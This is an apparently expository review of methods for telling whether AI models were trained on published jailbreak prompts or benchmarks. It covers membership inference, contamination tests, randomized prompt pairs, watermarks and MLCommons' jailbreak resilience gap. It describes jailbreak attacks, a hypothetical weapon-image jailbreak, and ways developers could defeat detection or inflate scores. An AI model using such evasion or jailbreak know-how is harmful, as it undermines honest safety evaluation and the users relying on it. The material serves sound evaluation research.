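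The method did better on text from the last stage of training. A variant of the score reached an AUC of 0.993 on 64-word answers that LLaVA's developers had used to teach it to follow instructions. On Wikipedia passages from the much earlier pretraining of its language model, no score exceeded an AUC of 0.688. Some of the 0.993 could reflect a difference in style, because GPT-4 wrote the non-member answers specially for the test. Safety training also tends to come late, but this possible difference in style makes the result weaker evidence that the method could find jailbreak prompts.

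The calculation requires the probability of every token, which many released systems don't provide. GPT-4 gave only the five highest probabilities at each position, so the team assumed a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 31,995. With this approximation, the best AUC on GPT-4 was 0.630 for the Flickr photographs and 0.815 for the DALL-E test.

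It is unclear what the 0.815 measures. The paper states that GPT-4 "likely does not see the member data in either dataset", which may be a slip for "non-member". If the sentence is correct as printed, there was no membership to detect, and the score measures how well real photographs were separated from generated ones. Even if it is a slip, nobody outside OpenAI has shown that GPT-4 trained on those photographs.

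### Testing several items together

It is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a single item. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, trained a LLaVA model themselves, so they knew what was in its data. They measured how closely its replies matched the reference answers for 1,000 items from the training data and 1,000 items outside it. Using this measure to separate the two groups gave an AUC of 0.567, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to large training sets and few passes through the data, which mean that each item affects the model only slightly.

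Pooling evidence across items helps the team, which reached an AUC above 0.8 on LLaVA with sets of only five items, all members or all non-members. Two of its four methods compare the model's answers at different temperatures (levels of randomness). At a low temperature, a model nearly always gives the answer it learned for a member. As the temperature rises, its answers for members drift away from the learned ones, and they change more than its answers for non-members do. A third method keeps the temperature fixed and compares the set with another whose status is known. These three methods need the reference answers as well as the images. The fourth needs only the images and measures how similar the model's repeated descriptions of the same image are.

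For jailbreak prompts, it would often be enough to infer whether a model was trained on a set of prompts. A developer that uses a public collection probably uses many prompts from it, and an evaluator may care more about the collection than about any single prompt.

### One image and one reply

*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models...* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind MaxRényi-K%) introduces CSA-MIA, which is designed to work with a single image and no probabilities. It asks the model once to describe the image "as accurately and specifically as possible". A separate model, CLIP, then turns the image and the description into lists of numbers, and the score is how similar the two lists are. The method assumes that models describe images they were trained on more accurately than other images.

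The team used the same kind of Flickr photographs as the 2024 study, 600 for each open model and 200 for each commercial one:

| Model | AUC | Members found at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.821 | 33.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.773 | 34.7% |
| LLaMA Adapter v2 | 0.812 | 25.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.736 | 27.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.738 | 27.0% |

Claude 3 returned no token probabilities at all, so methods like MaxRényi-K% could not run on it.

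To decide whether a model was trained on a particular image, the team sets the threshold at the average score of a set of known non-members (60 images by default). Roughly half of all non-members will score above that average, so the threshold will wrongly flag many of them. On LLaVA-1.5 it identified 90.3% of members, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 51% of non-members. A positive verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the model was trained on the image by only about 1.8.

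The commercial results also assume that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku trained on the older photographs, which the paper counts as members. Both models have training cutoffs in 2023, so they can't have trained on the photographs from 2024, but that doesn't show they trained on the older ones. If they didn't, the score reflected something else, such as older photographs being easier to describe.

Evaluators can't assume that a score that worked in one study will work in another. The same paper tried MaxRényi-K% on GPT-4 with Flickr photographs and got an AUC of 0.306, where the 2024 study had got 0.605 with the same settings. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance, and one this low means that GPT-4 was more confident about the new photographs than the old ones. The 2024 study used an earlier version of GPT-4, and the two studies received different numbers of token probabilities (20 and five).

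### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better methods would not solve the problem. (They are not the team that tested blank images.) Their argument concerns proof to a third party, such as a judge, that a commercial model trained on a particular item:

1. The accuser has to show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if it had not trained on the item. That requires a false positive rate that is both low and known.
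2. The relevant rate is specific to the item and the training process. It is the share of models, trained in the same way on the same data except for this item, that would still get an incriminating score.
3. Measuring it requires models of that kind. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and repeating the training of a large model would cost too much even if they did.
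4. The substitutes that outsiders can use measure a different rate.
5. Outsiders therefore can't put a limit on the false positive rate, and membership inference can't supply the proof.

Premise 4 needs the most defence, because published methods do report false positive rates. Researchers usually measure these rates on items that appeared after the model's training cutoff. Newer items differ in topic and style and mention later events, so a model may respond to them differently for reasons unrelated to training. Even perfectly matched items could give the wrong rate. Suppose half of all models would give the disputed item a suspicious score by chance, without having trained on it, and no model would do this for any other new item. A test on the other items would find a false positive rate of zero, even though the rate for the disputed item is 50%.

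Some researchers therefore compare items from just before the cutoff with items from just after it. This reduces the differences between the two groups, but it doesn't show whether the model was trained on older items, and stated cutoffs can be wrong. The developer may also have collected a particular source a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group of items from that source was in the training data.

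Others compare how a model responds to a published text and to drafts that its author never released. Zhang and colleagues object with a hypothetical case in which J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and might equally have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still be more familiar with "Harry Potter", because of the reviews, encyclopaedia entries and fan writing that the books inspired. Publishing a text changes what else is written online, and so changes the training data even of a model that was not trained on the text itself. A famous jailbreak prompt has the same effect on a smaller scale, because news stories quote it and other users adapt it.

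The argument allows some kinds of proof. If data owners plant randomly chosen items or statistical watermarks before training begins, evaluators can calculate the false positive rate. Verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive text that the evaluator did not supply, can also serve as proof. The chance of a false positive is then at most about the number of attempts divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. With 1,000 attempts and a billion plausible continuations, that is at most about one in a million. Outsiders can rarely count the plausible continuations, but for several sentences of unusual text the number is clearly enormous.

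### How far the argument reaches

An evaluator may need only evidence of membership, not proof. If CSA-MIA finds 33.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, a positive result should raise the odds of membership almost sevenfold. That figure is uncertain because the 5% comes from the substitute non-members that premise 4 calls into question. Evaluators can still reasonably use membership inference to choose which prompts to investigate by other means. Zhang and colleagues accept a similar use, in which researchers filter a large number of candidates before checking the remainder by hand.

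Premise 3 is also weaker for later stages of training than for pretraining. Hu and colleagues note that training a LLaVA model from existing components takes about a day on eight specialised processors. When a developer releases a model both before and after instruction training, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma 4, an evaluator could train the earlier version many times, with and without a disputed set of prompts, and measure the method's false positive rate. That rate would apply to the evaluator's training recipe, which may have differed from the developer's. But a rate that stayed low across many varied recipes would be much harder to dismiss than one measured on newer photographs.

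However, I find no gap in the reasoning about single items in closed models, and an evaluator may do best to ask a different question.

Suppose a benchmark's organisers wrote 400 jailbreak prompts, published 200 chosen at random and kept the rest secret. The two halves would differ only by chance, so an evaluator could calculate how often a given gap between the model's results on them would arise if publication had made no difference. This meets Zhang and colleagues' condition for a sound test, that the items were chosen at random from a known pool. The Harry Potter problem remains, because the published prompts may have inspired others that the developer trained on. That matters less for contamination, since close copies also count. The result would apply to the published half as a whole, and few existing collections are known to have been split in this way.

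### Tests for contaminated multimodal benchmarks

Contamination tests check whether a model's score on a benchmark depends on having memorised it. They change each item in a way that should not make it harder for a model that understands the question, and see if the score drops.

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, built two tests of this kind, called MM-Detect, that need only the model's answers. For multiple-choice questions about images, they shuffle the options so that the correct answer moves. For image captions, they hide a keyword and ask the model to supply it, then repeat this with the caption translated into Chinese and back. A model that can complete only the original wording was probably trained on it.

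To check the method, the team added 1,340 questions from the ScienceQA benchmark to the training data of a LLaVA model. A clean model scored 61.4% on the original questions and 61.5% after shuffling. Three contaminated versions scored 69.4% to 71.5% and lost 2.1 to 3.4 points after shuffling. In the caption test, contaminated models lost 3.4 to 6.1 points and the clean one lost 0.9.

Song and colleagues then tested 12 released models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop on multiple-choice questions, from 70.3% to 65.0% on ScienceQA's training questions. Its score on the test questions fell by 2.4 points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives margins of error of about 2.2 points for the first drop and 2.5 for the second, so the first is unlikely to be chance, but the second could be. A model that favours certain answer positions could also lose points after shuffling without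 having seen the questions.

The caption test raises a similar doubt. Its two largest drops, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, came on a recent dataset that the team had included as a contrast to older, more exposed ones. Either that dataset had leaked too or the test gives false alarms. Contamination could also go undetected. The team acknowledges that a developer could defeat the first test by shuffling the options during training, and that a model may generalise well enough to answer the changed items.

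Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-modal Semantic Perturbations*, rate option shuffling as unreliable and alter the image instead, so that a different answer becomes correct. In one example, a road sign with a speed limit of 35 becomes a sign with a limit of 45, while the rest of the scene keeps its layout. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick one of the wrong options at random to be the new correct answer.
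2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed caption for a picture in which that answer would be right.
3. Have an image generator redraw the picture from the caption, following the outlines of the original.
4. Discard any picture that doesn't clearly support the new answer.

If a model scores lower on the altered questions than on the originals, the method flags it as contaminated. The team trained models on the MMStar benchmark to see whether this works:

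| Model | Training on MMStar | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The clean models improved because the redrawn pictures often show the relevant detail more clearly. The method also detected models trained on reworded questions, which a search for matching text would miss. One such LLaVA model scored 62.2% on the original images and 40.8% on the altered ones.

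A lighter leak was much harder to detect. When Park and colleagues mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into 665,000 other training examples and trained for one pass, the score fell only from 51.8% to 50.0%. That is a difference of eight questions out of 440, which could easily be chance. The leak hadn't raised the model's score either, since the clean model scored 52.1% on the original images. The method also works only when the image determines the answer, and filtering out unsuitable questions left only 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 and fewer than 500 of MMStar's 1,500.

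### When the trained response is a refusal

All of these experiments used descriptions, captions or answers to questions. Safety training often pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal, and that weakens the tests in two ways.

The first concerns what the model learns to predict. In the instruction training that Hu and colleagues describe, a model learns to predict the answer from the image and the question, but not to predict the question itself. A model trained this way on a jailbreak prompt and a refusal learns to produce the refusal. There is little reason to expect it to be able to recite the prompt, so a failed attempt to extract the prompt is almost no evidence about safety training. A successful attempt would suggest that the prompt was in the pretraining text, perhaps on a web page about jailbreaks. It would not show that the developer had taught the model to refuse the prompt.

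The second is that thousands of prompts share one response. "I can't help with that" suits every harmful request, whereas "45" is the right answer to few questions about road signs. A model that has learned to refuse may refuse new harmful prompts as confidently as those in its training data, in which case MaxRényi-K% would give both a low score. CSA-MIA has nothing to compare with the image if the model declines to describe it. MM-Detect's shuffling test needs answer options, which jailbreak prompts don't have.

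Altering the image seems the most promising approach, because it can change the right response from a refusal to an answer. In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak prompt combines a photograph of a homemade weapon with a typed request for instructions to build the object shown. An evaluator replaces the weapon with a birdhouse and leaves the background and the text unchanged. The request is now harmless, but the model still refuses.

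A single refusal is consistent with several explanations. The model may have memorised the original prompt and be responding to the parts that haven't changed. It may tend to refuse any request worded like this one, including those it wasn't trained on. It may have failed to recognise the birdhouse, or an input filter may have blocked the typed words before they reached the model.

An evaluator can help distinguish memorisation from general caution by comparing how often a model refuses published and new prompts. Suppose the evaluator makes harmless versions of 200 published prompts and of 200 new prompts of the same kind, and the model refuses 45% of the first group and 42% of the second. The model can't have memorised the new prompts, so general caution would account for nearly all the refusals. If it refused 45% and 10%, memorisation could plausibly explain the gap, as long as the evaluator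 had matched the two groups and used a control model, as in the comparison of old and new jailbreak prompts. The evaluator could also ask the model to name the object in each picture, to identify refusals that might come from misreading the picture.

If the model helps with every harmless version, its refusals evidently depend on what the picture shows. That is a good sign, but the developer may still have trained it on the published prompts. Training on both harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, as in the WildJailbreak data, would teach the model to make this distinction, so this test becomes less likely to detect safety training as that training improves.

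If the evaluator replaces the weapon with a different weapon, a model that memorised the prompt and a model that understood it should both refuse, so the test can't distinguish between them.

### Prompts used in reinforcement learning

Developers can also use jailbreak prompts in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that receive a high reward. Most membership inference methods were designed for earlier training stages, which directly raise the probability of a given text. Reinforcement learning may reward correct or acceptable answers without training on a given text, so the usual signs of memorisation can be absent.

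Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a method called Self-Critique. It relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's answers to a path that has earned rewards:

1. The evaluator gives the model a problem, takes its most likely answer and records the entropy at each token.
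2. The evaluator shows the model that answer, asks for a different solution and records the entropies again.
3. The evaluator measures how similar the two sequences of entropies are, with a penalty if the answers differ in length. High similarity suggests that the model practised on the problem and can't easily leave the path it learned.

The team trained models on half of the problems in each of four collections, two from the AIME mathematics competition and two of logic puzzles. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged 0.51 and 0.53. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the AUC of 0.72 for its 2025 problems is based on 15 that the model had trained on and 15 that it hadn't. With so few problems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to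 0.90.

Tao and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, but the method needs a few token probabilities at each position. On the 2025 problems, the AUC was 0.702 with the three highest probabilities at each position and 0.716 with the top 50. An evaluator could therefore run it on a service that returns a few probabilities, as GPT-4 did, but not on one that returns only text.

Detection is harder when the model has already seen a problem in pretraining. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked widely into pretraining data, Self-Critique worked much better on the problems that showed the fewest signs of having leaked. Jailbreak prompts that have circulated online for years would probably be among the harder cases.

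Self-Critique is also harder to apply to refusals. A mathematics problem usually has several routes to its answer, so a model that can't find a second one may have trained on the problem. But a model that refuses a harmful request should refuse again when the evaluator asks for a different response, probably in a similarly short and confident reply. The two sequences of entropies would then look alike whether or not the model had trained on the prompt. To find out if any usable signal remains, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a reward for refusing, train on half of a jailbreak collection and check whether Self-Critique could pick out that half.

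## Planting randomly chosen prompts before a model is trained

With ordinary membership inference, outsiders cannot reliably estimate the false positive rate for a closed model. An evaluator who acts before the model is trained can make that estimate possible. The evaluator writes prompts in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which prompt in each pair to publish and which to keep secret. After the developer releases the model, the evaluator compares its behavior on the published prompts with its behavior on their secret counterparts.

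### Why a coin toss supplies the false positive rate

If the published prompts had no influence on a model, it may still refuse one prompt in a pair and answer the other, perhaps because one is harder. But a coin flip decided which prompt went online, and the model does not depend on that flip, so the refused prompt is equally likely to be the published one or its twin.

Zhang and colleagues, who made the case against ordinary membership inference, prove a more general version. An owner publishes one item picked at random from a set, and later ranks the whole set by a measure of the model's familiarity with each item. If the model is independent of the choice, the chance that the published item is among the top k is at most k divided by the size of the set, because only k items can hold the top k places. A single pair therefore gives a false positive rate of 50%, so the evaluator needs many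 pairs.

Privacy researchers have used a similar idea. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the auditor includes each test example in the training data with 50% probability, then guesses from the trained model which ones were included. An outside evaluator doesn't control the training data, only what they put online. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, designed a version for outsiders, who create two marked copies of each item and publish one at random. *RepoMark* (2025), a paper on auditing models that write code, calls this approach "contrastive marking".

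### The exact test

For jailbreak prompts, the procedure would be:

1. Write pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, type of attack and length, but different wording, scenarios and pictures.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. Publish the chosen prompt and store its twin offline.
3. Wait for a model whose training began after publication. Send it both members of every pair, in random order and with the same settings.
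4. Have a judge who doesn't know which prompts are public mark each response as a refusal or an answer.
5. Set aside the pairs that the model treated alike. Call the number of remaining pairs n, and the number in which it refused only the published prompt k.
6. Calculate the chance of k or more heads in n tosses of a fair coin:

   p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from n. In a made-up case with 200 pairs, the results are:

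| | Secret twin refused | Secret twin answered |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompt refused | 140 | 29 |
| Published prompt answered | 11 | 20 |

In 40 pairs, the model refused only one of the two prompts, and in 29 of those it refused the published one. The one-sided p-value is about 0.003, meaning that if publication had no effect on the model, 29 or more of the 40 refusals would fall on the published prompt about three times in a thousand. A split of 26 to 14 would give a p-value of 0.04, and 25 to 15 would give 0.08.

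This calculation holds even if one twin is harder than the other, because the coin flip is equally likely to select either one for publication. It also holds if the pairs are not independent of one another. Twenty-five variants of one template give an evaluator less information about a failure rate than 25 unrelated prompts would, but the randomness here comes from the coin flips, which are independent even when the prompts are not.

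The evaluator needs to fix the number of pairs and the direction of the test in advance. The one-sided test assumes that training on a jailbreak prompt makes a refusal more likely. If websites reprint the prompt alongside a harmful answer, training on those pages could have the opposite effect. A two-sided test allows for both possibilities and gives a p-value of about 0.006.

### What a positive result shows

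A low p-value is strong evidence that the published prompts influenced the system, and the difference in refusal rates gives an estimate of how much. The system refused 84.5% of the published prompts and 75.5% of the twins, so publication raised the refusal rate by about 9 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 15). A score based on the published prompts alone would overstate the system's resistance to new prompts of the same kind by about that much.

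The result doesn't show that the developer meant to game a test, since prompts can enter training data by accident, either directly or through copies and adaptations that other people posted.

The test also does not identify whether the prompts entered during pretraining, instruction training or reinforcement learning. With a hosted service, the prompts may have influenced only an input filter, or a list of blocked text that involved no training.

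### Experiments with images

Huang and colleagues tested their design on several kinds of model, including CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. For each photograph, they computed a faint pattern, then made one copy by adding the pattern to the pixels and another by subtracting it. They published one of the two copies, chosen at random, with the original caption. They then compared how closely CLIP matched each copy with the caption, rather than comparing refusals.

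The team marked 2,500 of 25,000 captioned photographs and fine-tuned CLIP on the full set. The test detected the marked photographs in none of 20 experiments before fine-tuning and in all 20 after a single pass through the data. The team had set the maximum false positive rate at 5%, a limit guaranteed by a mathematical proof based on the coin tosses. The 20 experiments without a false positive can't confirm that limit on their own, because they are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%.

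In a follow-up paper, *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2025) adapted the method to single images, again with an adjustable false positive rate. They also used it to check two methods meant to make a model forget particular images. Neither fully removed the images' influence from image classifiers or CLIP.

Faint pixel marks would probably work poorly for a test based on refusals. If two copies of a photograph differ only in a faint pattern, a chatbot is likely to refuse both, so few pairs would show a difference in refusals. For this kind of test, the two pictures in each pair need to show different scenes or objects.

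### Why a null result is weak

As with the excess gap, finding no difference doesn't rule out training on the published prompts, because the model may have learned to refuse their twins too. The test can detect less of this training when the model generalises better from its safety training. Suppose the model refuses 97% of both groups, and there are only six pairs in which it refuses one prompt but not the other. If it refused the published prompt in five of those pairs and the twin in the sixth, the p-value would be 0.11. It would have to refuse the published prompt in all six for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With only four such pairs, no result could reach that level.

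The prompts may also have affected the model too little for the test to detect. Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. When the classifier returned only a label, the test detected marked images in all 20 experiments if they made up 10% of the training data, but in only 8 of 20 if they made up 1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the test succeeded in all 20 experiments even at 1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each classifier memorised. A few hundred jailbreak prompts would normally make up far less than 1% of a large model's training data.

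The developer may also have collected only some of the prompts, or none. With labels alone, the test succeeded every time only if the developer used at least 70% of the 5,000 published CIFAR-10 images.

Developers can also remove items or weaken their influence. In the 2024 experiments, stopping training on CIFAR-100 after 20 passes instead of 80 cut detection to 3 of 20, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74.3% to 67.1%. However, Huang's 2026 thesis, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, describes a way of cleaning marked data that makes its use harder to detect while preserving the model's usefulness.

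### Watermarked benchmarks

Another way to build randomness into a dataset is to watermark its wording. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword test questions before release. For each new token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determined which half of the vocabulary counted as "green", and the program nudged the model towards green tokens. One reworded physics question had 73% green tokens, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

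The benchmark's owner tests a model by feeding it the reworded questions and recording which token it predicts as most likely at each position. If the model hasn't trained on these questions, about half of those tokens should be green. Training on them raises that share slightly, because the model partly memorises the wording.

Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, and mixed in three watermarked benchmarks between 0 and 16 times. The table gives the rise in each benchmark's score, in percentage points, and the p-value:

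| Times included | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU, 5,000 questions (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no rise; p = 0.5 | no rise; p = 0.5 | no rise; p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3; p = 0.001 | +3.1; p = 0.06 | +5.1; p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5; p = 0.000003 | +9.9; p = 0.00003 | +10.2; p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2; p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9; p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5; p < 10⁻¹² |

The test clearly detected every case that raised a score by more than about 5 points, and these are the cases that matter most. The one doubtful result came from the smallest benchmark. The test can detect tiny biases when it covers many tokens. After 16 inclusions of ARC-Easy, only 53% of the model's predictions were green, but the test covered about 47,000 predictions.

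The p-value is the probability that an uncontaminated model would score at least as high as the tested model. Among 1,000 uncontaminated models, about one would have a p-value of 0.001 or less. Sander and colleagues incorrectly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the tested model did not train on the benchmark.

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) made several reworded versions of each benchmark, watermarked each with its own key, and chose one at random to serve as the public version, keeping the others secret. They then continued training Pythia 1B, an open model, on 6.7 billion tokens that included the public versions of four benchmarks once each. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the total. A paired test comparing the model's perplexity on the public and secret versions gave p-values of 0.0001 for TriviaQA, 0.0003 for ARC-Challenge,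 0.0007 for MMLU and 0.000007 for GSM8K. Five standard membership inference scores did no better than guessing on the same model.

STAMP randomly picks one version of a whole benchmark instead of choosing separately for each question, so a key that happened to produce more predictable wording could cause a false alarm. To check for this, the team applied the public keys to other questions that the contaminated model had not seen. The p-values ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across the four benchmarks, so the keys alone didn't trigger the test. About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001.

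STAMP needs the probability a model gives to each input token. The test by Sander and colleagues needs the weights or the developer's cooperation, and it loses power if the tested model divides text into different tokens. Two other methods need only the text a model writes. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes one that looks for a watermark in the outputs of a model fine-tuned on a reworded dataset. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026; a different Huang) describes another that makes small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often. It detected fine-tuning on three datasets with p-values below 0.01, and still worked when watermarked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

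All of these methods depend on the model learning the watermarked text itself, so they are poorly suited to safety training. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that their test would not detect training only on the answers, which is common in safety training. Comparing refusals of published prompts with refusals of their secret twins avoids the problem because it measures the behaviour that the training changes. However, the experiments above used pictures, captions and ordinary text, so they don't show how well the comparison would detect training on jailbreak prompts.

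### Extracting a planted string

Evaluators can also try verbatim extraction, which means getting the model to recite the published prompts word for word. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers usually require the recited passage to be long, for example 50 tokens, and hard to guess. They also keep their own input short or seemingly unrelated to the passage, so that the model can't copy or deduce the rest. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that isn't evidence about its training data, because the continuation is easy to guess. The stock phrases that many jailbreak prompts share are weak evidence for the same reason.

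Planting a random string, known as a canary, makes the odds easier to calculate. An evaluator could attach a random nine-digit number, which has a billion possible values, to each published prompt. Even if the model never recites the number, the evaluator can rank it against other random numbers by the probability the model assigns to each.

Random strings also avoid the Harry Potter problem, since nobody is likely to write about a meaningless number. But a developer could easily strip the numbers and still train on the prompts. If the model recited a number, that would show it had learned the published page, but not that the developer had trained it to refuse the prompt.

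Stronger marks are easier to detect but change the item more. In *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which also marks data before publication, more intense marks made images easier for a model to memorise but distorted them more. Some jailbreak prompts work only with particular wording, so an evaluator who rewords or marks one should check that it still works.

### Practical limits

None of these designs works for prompts that are already public. Someone has to prepare the pairs before publication and then wait for developers to collect data and train new models, so the first results may take months or years. The method suits organisations that plan to maintain a benchmark over several generations of models.

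Testing a hosted model also reveals the secret twins to the developer, which receives every prompt and may log it. If the developer later trains on both members of a pair, the difference between them could disappear. The evaluator should therefore use fresh pairs for each release. At 200 pairs per test, 600 pairs would last for three releases. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because the evaluator can run them privately.

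A sequential test can make the supply of pairs last longer. Huang and colleagues check pairs one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Their method keeps the false positive rate below its limit however early they stop, whereas repeating the ordinary coin-toss calculation after each pair and stopping at the first low p-value would produce too many false positives. On CLIP, they needed about 1,750 of the 2,500 pairs after one pass of fine-tuning and about 300 after three.

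A developer could also accuse the evaluator of writing the secret twins after seeing the model and choosing ones that it happens to answer. Huang and colleagues recommend depositing a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from both sets of prompts, with a third party before publication. The third party can later use the code to confirm that nobody has changed the prompts.

The prompts must also be safe to publish, which rules out working attacks that would yield weapon instructions or sexual images of real people. The evaluator could instead use requests that a model should refuse but whose answers would do little damage, such as an insulting caption for a picture of an invented person. But developers may put less effort into training against such mild requests, so a null result on them would be weak evidence about whether a developer had trained on more dangerous prompts.

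## Secret test sets and measures of attack cost

Planting prompts requires an evaluator to publish half of them and wait for new models. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how well a model resists jailbreaks can instead use a held-out set, a collection of test prompts that are all kept private so that developers can't train models on them. A model can't score well on such a set by memorising the prompts, but it may still score well because it was trained on the same family of attacks.

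### How held-out prompts leak

As with planted pairs, testing a hosted model on a secret test set reveals the prompts to its developer, so after the first test the evaluator can't rule out that the developer trained later models on the set.

Reporting a failure also reveals the prompt to the developer, after which it counts as a known prompt. An evaluator who finds a dangerous jailbreak has good reason to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

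Repeated use of a secret test set can inflate scores even if the developer never sees a prompt. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If the set has 200 prompts and each version would resist 80% of similar attacks in the long run, luck alone would raise the best score to about 85%, assuming the versions' results vary independently. An evaluator can prevent this by scoring the chosen version on new prompts.

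### AILuminate's resilience gap

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, released a draft jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe its main measure:

resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate on the same requests under attack

The safe rate is the share of answers that a judge, here a language model, finds acceptable. The requests for systems that read images come from MSTS, a public collection of 400 English prompts built on 200 images. The harm usually comes from combining the image and the text, such as a picture of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?" MLCommons recorded the answers to the plain prompts, then applied two attack tactics to each prompt and recorded the answers again.

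It tested five open-weight systems and published the results without naming the systems or the tactics. The average safe rates were:

| Type of harm | Plain requests | Under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crimes | 79.71% | 51.43% | 28.29 points |
| Violent crimes | 74.00% | 60.43% | 13.57 points |
| Sex-related crimes | 85.33% | 62.50% | 22.83 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 93.25% | 63.38% | 29.88 points |
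| Other | 87.60% | 58.80% | 28.80 points |
| Overall | 83.25% | 57.98% | 25.27 points |

The average conceals large differences. One tactic produced a violating answer every time on one system and never on another. The other tactic lowered every system's safe rate by 3 to 20 points, so a benchmark using only that tactic would have shown an average gap of at most 20 points. One of the five systems scored better under attack than without it, which can happen when an attack confuses a model into giving a harmless answer.

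MLCommons also tested 39 text systems, whose average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. It describes the drop for images as "even larger" in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The larger drop doesn't show that images make models more vulnerable, because the two tests used different requests, tactics and systems.

The grades given with the scores are relative to a reference system, so they can sound better than the underlying rates. On MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results page, a text system can earn a "Good" while giving violating answers to as many as 23.1% of prompts.

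### The judge's share of the gap

MLCommons used the same judge before and after the attacks, but the judge's error rates may have been different under attack. Among answers to plain image prompts, it missed 5.5% of the violating ones and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the acceptable ones. If those rates also held under attack, the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise the resilience gap from 25 points to about 30.

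The image judge may have been less accurate on attack prompts. When MLCommons tested the text judge on such prompts, it missed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. If attacks confused the image judge as much, the corrected gap would be only about 14 points.

The text results are even less certain. The judge flagged 20.1% of the answers to plain text requests, which is below its false alarm rate on attack prompts, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on plain requests. If it was as accurate on those as the image judge was on plain prompts, the true gap for text would be about 6 points instead of 20. The 6-point figure shows how large a gap the judge's errors could produce. It is not a better estimate, because MLCommons measured the text judge on only 921 items, which may not resemble the benchmark's answers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the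 text judge is not accurate enough for a full release.

### Secret attacks on public requests

MLCommons keeps secret which attacks it chose, how it implemented them, and which papers they came from. The attack techniques themselves are publicly known, and so are the requests MLCommons applies them to. The text requests come from AILuminate's public practice set and the image requests from MSTS.

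This combination stops developers from training on the exact attack prompts, but not on the requests inside them. Suppose a model is safe on 80% of plain requests and 60% of attacked ones, and its developer then trains it on the public requests. If the model learns to refuse only the plain versions, the rates might become 95% and 60%. The resilience gap would grow from 20 points to 35, although the model would be no less safe. If it also learns to recognise the same requests inside an attack, the rates might become 95% and 85%. The gap would shrink to 10 points, but the model may be no better at resisting attacks that carry other requests.

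A model with poor safety can also have a small gap. If its safe rate falls from 40% to 35%, the gap is only 5 points, so readers need both rates.

MLCommons tells the owners of the tested systems about the attacks privately, as is usual for security flaws. The owners can then protect their users, but they can also train later models on the attacks, which makes the same test less informative for those models.

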